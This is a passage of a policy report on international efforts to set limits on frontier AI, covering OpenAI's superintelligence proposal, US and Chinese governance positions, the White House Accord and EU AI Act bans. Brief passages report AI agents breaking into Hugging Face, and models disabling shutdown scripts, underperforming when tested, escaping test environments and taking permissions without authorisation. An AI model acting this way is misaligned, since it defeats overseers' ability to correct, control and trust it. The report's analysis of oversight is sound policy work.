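In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards based on two principles. The first is that developers should accept limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, though these could loosen over time. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want the test at the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor the model. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on common measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring needed at each stage, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*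 (2026).

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures. A general measure like this might show roughly how advanced a model is, but not whether it can help with a pathogen, and developers would have to agree on the test text before comparing results.

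One sentence in the proposal is closer to a red line than anything in OpenAI's framework. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment, but they do not say what would count as giving up control or who would judge it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

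### Companies as judges of their own limits

The main objection to threshold policies is that the same company sets the limit, judges whether its model has reached it and can rewrite the rule. At OpenAI, the leadership makes the final decision on safeguards and release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its threshold policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. All of these people work for or oversee a business that earns money by releasing models.

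If a company promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without saying what is sufficient, outsiders will find it hard to show that it broke its promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, praised the framework's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the sections on safeguards mostly do not specify how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

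Developers reply that they have added checks on their own judgement. Anthropic publishes every change to its policy, protects staff who report violations, and gives unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board, must both approve any decision to go ahead that the company justifies largely by the risks other developers' models already pose. External reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust has to approve their selection. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

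OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get "deep access" to internal models and systems. This includes source code, training data and unfinished versions of models when an evaluation needs them. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI announced the agreements under pressure, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and California sued OpenAI. The company said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government.

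Outside evaluation substantially answers the charge that nobody outside a company can check its tests. Evaluators with access to training data can find problems that the company has missed or would prefer not to publicise, and a critical public report could make a release embarrassing. Outside evaluation does less to answer the complaint about who decides. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers outside opinions as one part of the evidence, and the company's leadership can still reject the group's advice.

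## The United States: no global governance of AI

Most companies with threshold policies are American, so the US government could do more than any other to turn their limits into common rules. The Biden administration endorsed the early international texts on AI safety. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI and instead offers other countries American technology and voluntary promises from American companies.

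### From Bletchley to Paris

In October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. His administration then endorsed the Bletchley declaration, sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened. None of these texts set a red line for frontier models. Biden set his firmest limits on his own government. Rules from October 2024 forbade national security agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on nuclear weapons.

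Biden's officials also wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that the country had to adopt AI for defence faster than its rivals. In its last days, the administration announced a "diffusion framework" that restricted exports of advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. Trump repealed it. His science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, later reminded an Indian audience that the framework had put their country in the second tier, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Both administrations wanted to keep the American lead, but Biden's also limited exports and supported safety declarations, while Trump's promotes exports and avoids most of the declarations.

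Trump revoked Biden's order on safety tests on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful". Three weeks after the revocation, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said American AI must stay free of ideological bias and never become a tool of authoritarian censorship.

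The United States then declined to sign the Paris statement. This showed that the new administration would not sign even a mild declaration if it disliked the emphasis, but it was not a rejection of red lines themselves, because the statement contained no thresholds or prohibitions.

A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, noted that the declaration's preference for voluntary measures matched the administration's positions. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) credited Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". By then the other governments had largely shifted their focus in the same way, so the United States could endorse their text without changing its policy.

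### Three speeches at the United Nations

On 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, interprets his message as meaning that the UN would never dictate American AI policy.

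Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that nobody was proposing this. In NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, he called it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into regulating AI, and said that regulation remained with sovereign states. Gill was right about the UN's existing AI bodies, which are forums for discussion. But the Global Call's signatories wanted robust enforcement, so Kratsios had some reason to think that others hoped for more than discussion.

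Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, and compared people who warn of AI disasters to people who had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* pointed out that the 2018 UN climate report he was referring to did not predict that everyone would die. Trump also renamed AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

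Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day with a broader objection. In 2025 he had objected to international bodies taking control of AI. Now he also warned against talks that might lead there, saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". Anews' *US totally rejects any attempt to control superintelligence* (2026) reports his argument that the United States had already acted to keep AI development safe, so there was no reason to pause it or to build new global structures. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* lists his examples: work with developers on testing new capabilities, clearinghouses for fixing software vulnerabilities, and guidance on how existing law applies to harmful uses.

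The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the same meeting and asked for international cooperation on AI's risks. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, wrote that they went to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, found that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. This is a fair comparison of their speeches, but China had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for a new institution either.

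### Why the administration refuses

Trump most often argues against global governance of AI by saying that the United States is winning. After meeting Xi in September 2026, he agreed to a hotline for dangerous AI incidents but ruled out closer cooperation. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times.

This is a serious objection to some kinds of agreement. To verify that nobody is training a forbidden model, inspectors might need to see how a company trains its models, and the country with the best methods has the most to lose from showing them. The objection is weaker against limits that require little access to verify, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. A lead is also useful in negotiations, so a government that expected to lose its lead might want to settle the rules early, but Trump says he intends to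 keep the American lead.

The administration also fears rules that would bind only the United States. "China has no guardrails, by the way," Trump said in November 2026, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He added that he opposed any regulation that would put his country in "a deep second position". Journalists, lawsuits or whistleblowers would probably expose an American company that broke a treaty, while a breach in a Chinese laboratory might never come to light. The United States could then be complying without knowing whether China was. But this is a reason to insist on verification, and the administration has not said that it would accept limits on frontier models if China's compliance could be checked. Trump's claim about China is also wrong, since Chinese law already regulates domestic AI services.

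The United States also distrusts international bodies. Kratsios told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", and in New Delhi he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control. He wants each country to write its own laws and buy the best technology available, without first trying to build everything itself. He calls this "real AI sovereignty". He has also offered American help, telling Asian and Pacific ministers about a new order promoting exports of complete packages of American AI (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

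Many governments want American AI more than they want a treaty, but a country that relies on American models depends on decisions made in Washington. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that US government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The episode also shows that the administration is willing to stop a model when it makes the decision itself.

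The fourth reason is free speech. If an international body could define which AI outputs are unsafe, governments that censor their own citizens would have a say in the definition. In July 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from buying models that he considered ideologically biased, and Vance's warning in Paris about censorship came from the same concern. The argument has some force against a text like the Paris statement, which addresses the integrity of information, but little against a ban on self-replicating systems, which would not restrict what anyone can say or read.

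The administration does cooperate with other countries on some AI issues. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that American officials were talking with allies about coordinated responses to certain national security threats. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and chips, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology. In all of these arrangements, Washington chooses its partners and nobody gains authority over American companies.

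### The White House Accord

A week after his UN speech, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The document is one page long and describes four layers of control inside and around each company:

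- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work, and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

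One promise in the first layer resembles a red line on behaviour. Companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July. But none of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model that does it again, or to withdraw the model from the market. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to stop in the extreme case, but it is stronger on outside scrutiny.

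The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories did not appoint a common auditor or agree on a testing method, though they will meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two companies could pass very different audits and both claim to have complied.

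The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Developers hope their threshold policies will be codified in this way.

### AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons

Trump himself has proposed one international control. He told the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios first spoke to the Security Council, that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has outlawed biological weapons since 1975, but no inspectorate checks whether its members comply. Trump planned an AI verification system "that everyone can trust" and hoped the UN would play a constructive part (Rev, *Donald Trump United Nations General Assembly*).

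The proposal would use AI to enforce an older limit on states rather than limit AI itself, so it does not address the campaigners' worry that a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen. Trump did not explain how the system would work. Software might compare what a government declares with the equipment its laboratories buy and the research its scientists publish, then flag mismatches. People would still have to investigate them, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. Other countries would also want a say in how the system was built and what happened after it flagged a mismatch. To arrange that, the United States would probably have to give an international body some of the authority that Kratsios rejected the next day.

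A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". It is unclear how far officials took Trump's plan after that.

### Opposition at home

Some members of Congress want much stricter limits than the administration does. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require companies to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying advanced AI systems. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building new data centres. A moratorium would slow the whole industry, whether or not any particular model was dangerous, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closer to a licensing scheme. Both are domestic measures, so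 neither would directly restrain a developer in China.

The administration says that the warnings are exaggerated and that delay would help China. In September 2026, Trump told a technology conference by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax" and that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he blamed "negative forces" for the predictions but added that he was not against some guardrails. The next day, Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) reported that he was resisting AI leaders' calls for more government oversight. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has argued more moderately that the United States must not fall behind but should keep the ability to intervene.

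The administration has also used its power against Anthropic because the company refused to remove protections on its technology. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) called this "a regulatory approach". In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what he saw as a costly patchwork of state AI laws. The administration has therefore tried to stop American states from writing their own AI rules while telling other countries to write theirs.

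Trump's tone changed after Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections, as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) recounts. In an interview that week he said "I don't mind guardrails", and that he was ready to work with Democrats on them, provided they did not let China get ahead. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported this as a sign of openness, but it was close to what he had said in September. The larger change was in Congress, which Democrats would control from January 2027. Any guardrails they agreed with Trump would be American law and would come after the Global Call's deadline.

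## China: bottom lines at home, the UN abroad

China's government supports global governance of AI, which the Trump administration rejects, and wants the UN to lead it. At home, it requires companies to register many public-facing AI services and assess them before release. Chinese officials say both at home and abroad that humans must control AI and that China will hold a "bottom line" on safety, but they have said much less about which acts would breach that line.

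### Bottom lines, red lines and worst cases

Chinese policy texts use two words for a limit. A red line (红线, *hongxian*) is a boundary that nobody may cross, and officials often attach a number or a map to it. The best-known example is the farmland red line, which requires China to keep at least 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares) of arable land. A bottom line (底线, *dixian*) is a minimum that officials must hold while they pursue other goals. The term tends to refer to what the state wants to protect, whereas "red line" refers to what people must not do, but writers often use the two interchangeably.

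In bottom-line thinking (底线思维, *dixian siwei*), officials start from the worst plausible outcome and prepare to prevent it or limit the damage. Xi Jinping has asked them to do this for risks ranging from finance to ideology. In policy texts, the phrase usually introduces monitoring, early warning and emergency plans. It can help justify a ban but does not itself prohibit anything.

An official text can invoke a bottom line without specifying much. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, produces the country's main guidance on AI risks. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes the principle 严守安全底线 ("strictly hold the safety bottom line"), then calls for timely measures against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. Almost any serious risk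 fits one of these categories, and "timely measures" could mean a software patch or a ban.

The word 安全 (*anquan*) is also ambiguous because it means both "safety" and "security". TC260 chose "safety" for its English title, while the foreign ministry's English phrase is "the bottom line of security". Chinese officials use the word to cover the security of the state as well as dangerous models, though a foreign reader may think only of the models. China Daily quotes a commentary on the regulator's website by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He wrote that the 2025 version of the framework guards the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

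### Two plans for the world

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It consists mostly of general principles, such as human control of AI, risk-based testing, and every country's equal right to develop the technology. China also said it opposed certain uses of AI, including manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation and interfering in other countries' affairs. These uses are specific, but the declaration is not binding. They also concern what governments do to each other, while the Global Call's campaigners worry as much about what a model might do by itself. In the same text, China supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, almost three years before Finland and Norway published their appeal.

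China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan's 13 points cover cooperation on subjects such as data, computing infrastructure, energy use, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, China proposed risk assessments, shared information about threats and joint emergency response. The plan contains no prohibitions and puts no enforceable duties on companies.

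*Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the plan and related initiatives as proof that China turns its visions into action. Much of that action has been about access to AI. For example, China and Zambia co-chair a UN group that promotes training and technical capacity, and one of its meetings drew more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and organisations. Such support probably matters more to many poorer governments than a ban on self-replicating models does, but it doesn't show which AI systems China thinks nobody should build.

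### The safety frameworks

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a non-binding document that covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to exclude sensitive material on these subjects from training data. Excluding this material is stricter than training a model to refuse, since users cannot easily extract what the model never learned, but it may also make the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

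On loss of control, Version 2.0 recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It combines general principles with advice to developers, but does not name any behaviour that a model must never show.

TC260 describes dangerous behaviour in more detail in version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026. Its examples include models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems. TC260 also warns about systems that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation. In 2024, scientists asked governments to ban much of this behaviour, but TC260 classes it as a risk for developers and regulators to manage.

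One phrase in the new version does point towards shared limits. TC260 wants China to "actively study" 应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则 ("consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks"). Such norms could include prohibitions, or they could be agreed methods for testing models or reporting accidents. In the same paragraph, the committee calls innovation and development in AI the "first priority" (第一要务), so it is not asking companies to slow down during the study.

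Some of the other risks in version 3.0 would be hard to discuss with Washington. TC260 counts it as a safety risk when "certain countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, points out that the committee also included threats to ideological security and treated the right not to be forced to take sides as a criterion of trustworthy AI. An American negotiator could accept much of the passage on rogue models and still reject the document's broader idea of safety.

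### Emergency plans and duties on companies

In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The plan is an example of bottom-line thinking, because officials prepare for a disaster without first deciding which models or uses to forbid. In September 2025, TC260 added guidelines for generative AI providers, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and advise companies on what to do before, during and after an emergency.

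Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. Under binding measures in force since August 2023, companies must register generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and must pass a security assessment before release. They must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers adopt threshold policies, like those some Chinese organisations already propose voluntarily.

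These measures also leave a gap that matters for red lines on behaviour. They apply to services for the public, so an assessment before release would come too late if a model copied itself or attacked another system while still inside the company training it.

China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026 and contain some of its clearest prohibitions. The regulator's December 2025 draft barred providers from offering services that encourage suicide or self-harm or that harm users through emotional manipulation, and required a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. These provisions forbid specific behaviour and place a duty on companies, but they address psychological harm to individual users.

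Chinese regulators have begun to extend companies' duties to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that three agencies issued a policy in May 2026 identifying "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, expects to be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could turn some of TC260's examples into enforceable prohibitions, or only require better monitoring.

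### The Xiong'an Vision

Participants from politics, universities, research institutes and business issued the Xiong'an Vision on 26 October 2026, after a three-day forum on global governance in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Some reports wrongly treat it as a Chinese government proposal. According to Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026), the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted the forum, nearly 400 people attended, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a speech. The text praises Xi's ideas throughout, so it is a fair guide to the views Beijing favours, but attendance did not commit any state to it.

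Only one of the ten points in the 2026 Global Governance Forum's vision document deals with AI. In the full text, published in People's Daily Online's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026), participants asked for the UN to be the core platform for AI governance and for every country to take part on equal terms. They wanted people to build open-source AI responsibly, prevent its misuse and keep it 始终置于人类掌控之下 ("always under human control"). They compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand li in a day, and hoped it would run fast and steadily. In 2023, China warned the Security Council against letting AI become a "runaway horse", according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Both images express a general principle, and the participants added no prohibition or duty on companies.

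### What China asks for at the UN

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, set out his government's position in the same Security Council debate as Kratsios, on 23 September 2026. Fu wanted countries to coordinate their AI strategies and technical standards and to form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", according to The Irish Times. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. He wanted companies, especially "tech giants", to submit to legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

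One determined government can block a framework that depends on consensus, and even a majority can be hard to find. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Russian draft on AI governance divided a General Assembly committee that November. As long as the United States rejects global governance, China can support a consensus framework without having to accept specific terms, though this does not show that its offer is insincere.

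Fu's second theme was access. He said in the statement quoted by etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) that AI should not become 富國和富人的遊戲 ("a game for rich countries and rich people"). A month later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said every country should gain the basic capability to develop AI independently. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025, as Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026) reports.

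China's promise of access relies heavily on open models, which anyone can download and modify. That reliance could conflict with a strict red line. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot then repair every copy, so the developer of a highly capable open model might be unable to meet the red line's burden of proof. China would then have to restrict some of its most popular exports or persuade other countries that removing dangerous training data was enough.

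Fu's third theme was opposition to forming exclusive 小圈子 ("small circles") in technology and forcing countries to take sides. The Irish Times understood this as a criticism of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. In China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024), Fu had already objected to a few countries deciding how the world should govern AI.

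China was not on the published list of signatories to the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, even though it favours international oversight through the UN. One reason may be that a small group of mostly European leaders drafted the text. Another may be that the signatories wanted mandatory independent testing, whereas Chinese regulators rely on official standards and assessments that they control. But China has launched its own organisation, which only some countries have joined, so it does not object to every initiative that starts without universal membership.

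Guo responded to the warnings from American AI researchers that September by calling for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He argued that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, so the UN should have the main role.

China has been most specific about weapons. Two days after the Global Call appeared, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the world must prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, as CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports. However, China has defined the banned category narrowly. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on such weapons, it described unacceptable systems as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able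 to evolve by themselves. A very dangerous weapon could fall outside this definition by lacking just one of these features, for instance if it had an off switch.

### Preparing for commitments, or serving other ends

One explanation for this language is that Beijing is preparing for international commitments. TC260's interest in norms on catastrophic risk and the similarity between China's domestic and diplomatic texts support this explanation. In version 3.0, TC260 hoped for a widely agreed global framework 早日 ("at an early date"), and Fu made the same request nine days later. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), presents a clearly visible bottom line of security as part of China's "commitment to the world".

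Shared wording is weak evidence, however, because Chinese officials tend to repeat what their leader has said. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in order to "strengthen the line of security", prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. TC260 reproduced that passage almost phrase for phrase two months later. The committee might have been preparing for negotiations or just following the president.

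The alternative explanation is that the language serves domestic control and China's standing abroad. Sheehan and Singer noted that the drafters of version 2.0 published an English translation and mentioned international cooperation, but released the framework during China's own cybersecurity week instead of at the UN General Assembly a week later. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese technical standards. They concluded that version 2.0 was mainly a guide for Chinese officials and companies, and was not "laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement on AI".

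TC260 released version 3.0 at the following year's cybersecurity week, which again suggests a domestic audience. In Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analyst of Chinese technology policy expects the internet regulator to keep to its domestic system while the new cooperation organisation represents China and its partners abroad. If so, China might never propose its strict domestic rules at the UN. Its diplomats would still benefit from the contrast with Washington, especially among developing countries that want both technology and a vote on the rules.

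Beijing may be sincere about the danger of AI and still prefer to deal with it through its own regulators. Sheehan and Singer argue that a document written for Chinese regulators is more likely to reflect what officials really think than one written to impress foreigners. The Communist Party also has its own reason to fear a system that escapes human control, since it would escape the party's control as well.

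Current evidence favors the domestic explanation for the lack of specific prohibitions in China's international proposals. China has set detailed duties for its companies but has proposed mostly general principles internationally. It might still accept a narrow limit on certain subjects and with certain partners, as it did in its 2024 agreement with the United States on nuclear weapons.

China would give strong evidence that it is preparing for commitments if it drafted a UN text that defined a forbidden behaviour, such as unauthorised self-replication, and applied the ban to its own laboratories. Offering to let foreign experts verify compliance would also be strong evidence, as would holding back a profitable open model because of a limit China wanted others to accept. The mandatory standard for agents will be informative too, particularly if it covers models before release and China then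 proposes the same rules abroad. If China rejected a precise ban negotiated at the UN with developing countries fully involved, its complaints about small circles could no longer explain the refusal.

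## The European Union and the United Kingdom: law and testing at home

The European Union and the United Kingdom both support international work on frontier AI, but each has put most of its effort into domestic measures. The EU has a law that prohibits some uses of AI and fines companies that break it. The UK has no comparable law, but a government institute tests frontier models, and the prime minister now cites the institute's findings when he argues for an international agreement. The EU and the UK have also signed a binding treaty on AI, which had not entered into force by late October 2026.

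### What EU law forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that nobody may sell, put into service or use in the EU. The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating or deceiving people so that they make harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- social scoring, where someone's behaviour or character leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
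- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
- building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searches for missing people

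The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

For the first 18 months, however, these bans had little enforcement. In its 2026 review of the list, the European Commission noted that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states were still choosing the authorities responsible for enforcement.

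In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more bans, which apply from 2 December. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

These additions are the closest Article 5 comes to a limit on what a general-purpose model may do. Selling a system is illegal if its developer intends it to produce such material. If the developer intends something else, as with an ordinary image generator, selling it is illegal only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. The legislators give examples of safeguards such as refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. They consider safeguards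 adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

For developers of general-purpose systems, the ban works more like a threshold than a strict red line. The legislators wrote that it should not stop anyone from developing the capability. Almost everyone agrees that the material is abhorrent, yet the EU chose a test that most image generators could pass. Legislators would probably be at least as reluctant to impose a stricter test on language models, which have many more legitimate uses.

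The July regulation also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone any of the eight original bans. A practical advantage of red lines is that a ban needs less preparation than a duty to manage risk. A company can stop scraping facial images without waiting for a technical standard.

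### What the list leaves out

Article 5 does not mention most of the campaigners' examples for frontier AI. It contains no ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, or on systems that nobody can switch off.

The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, deliberately excludes AI systems that companies or governments sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 gives part of the reason. Member states' defence policy is subject to public international law, which the legislators called "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The EU therefore left it to international rules to govern AI weapons.

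The national security exclusion is less clear-cut. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Police who use face recognition to look for a terrorist suspect could plausibly claim to be protecting either one. The analysis warns of legal uncertainty but adds that other laws may limit the damage.

Loss of control is mostly missing too. The ban on manipulation could apply to some AI deception. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that tricked users into handing over their savings might fall under the ban. This wording would be much harder to apply to a model that deliberately did badly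 on a safety test, and it would not cover one that copied itself to another server without deceiving anyone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses loss of control, but as a risk for developers to manage.

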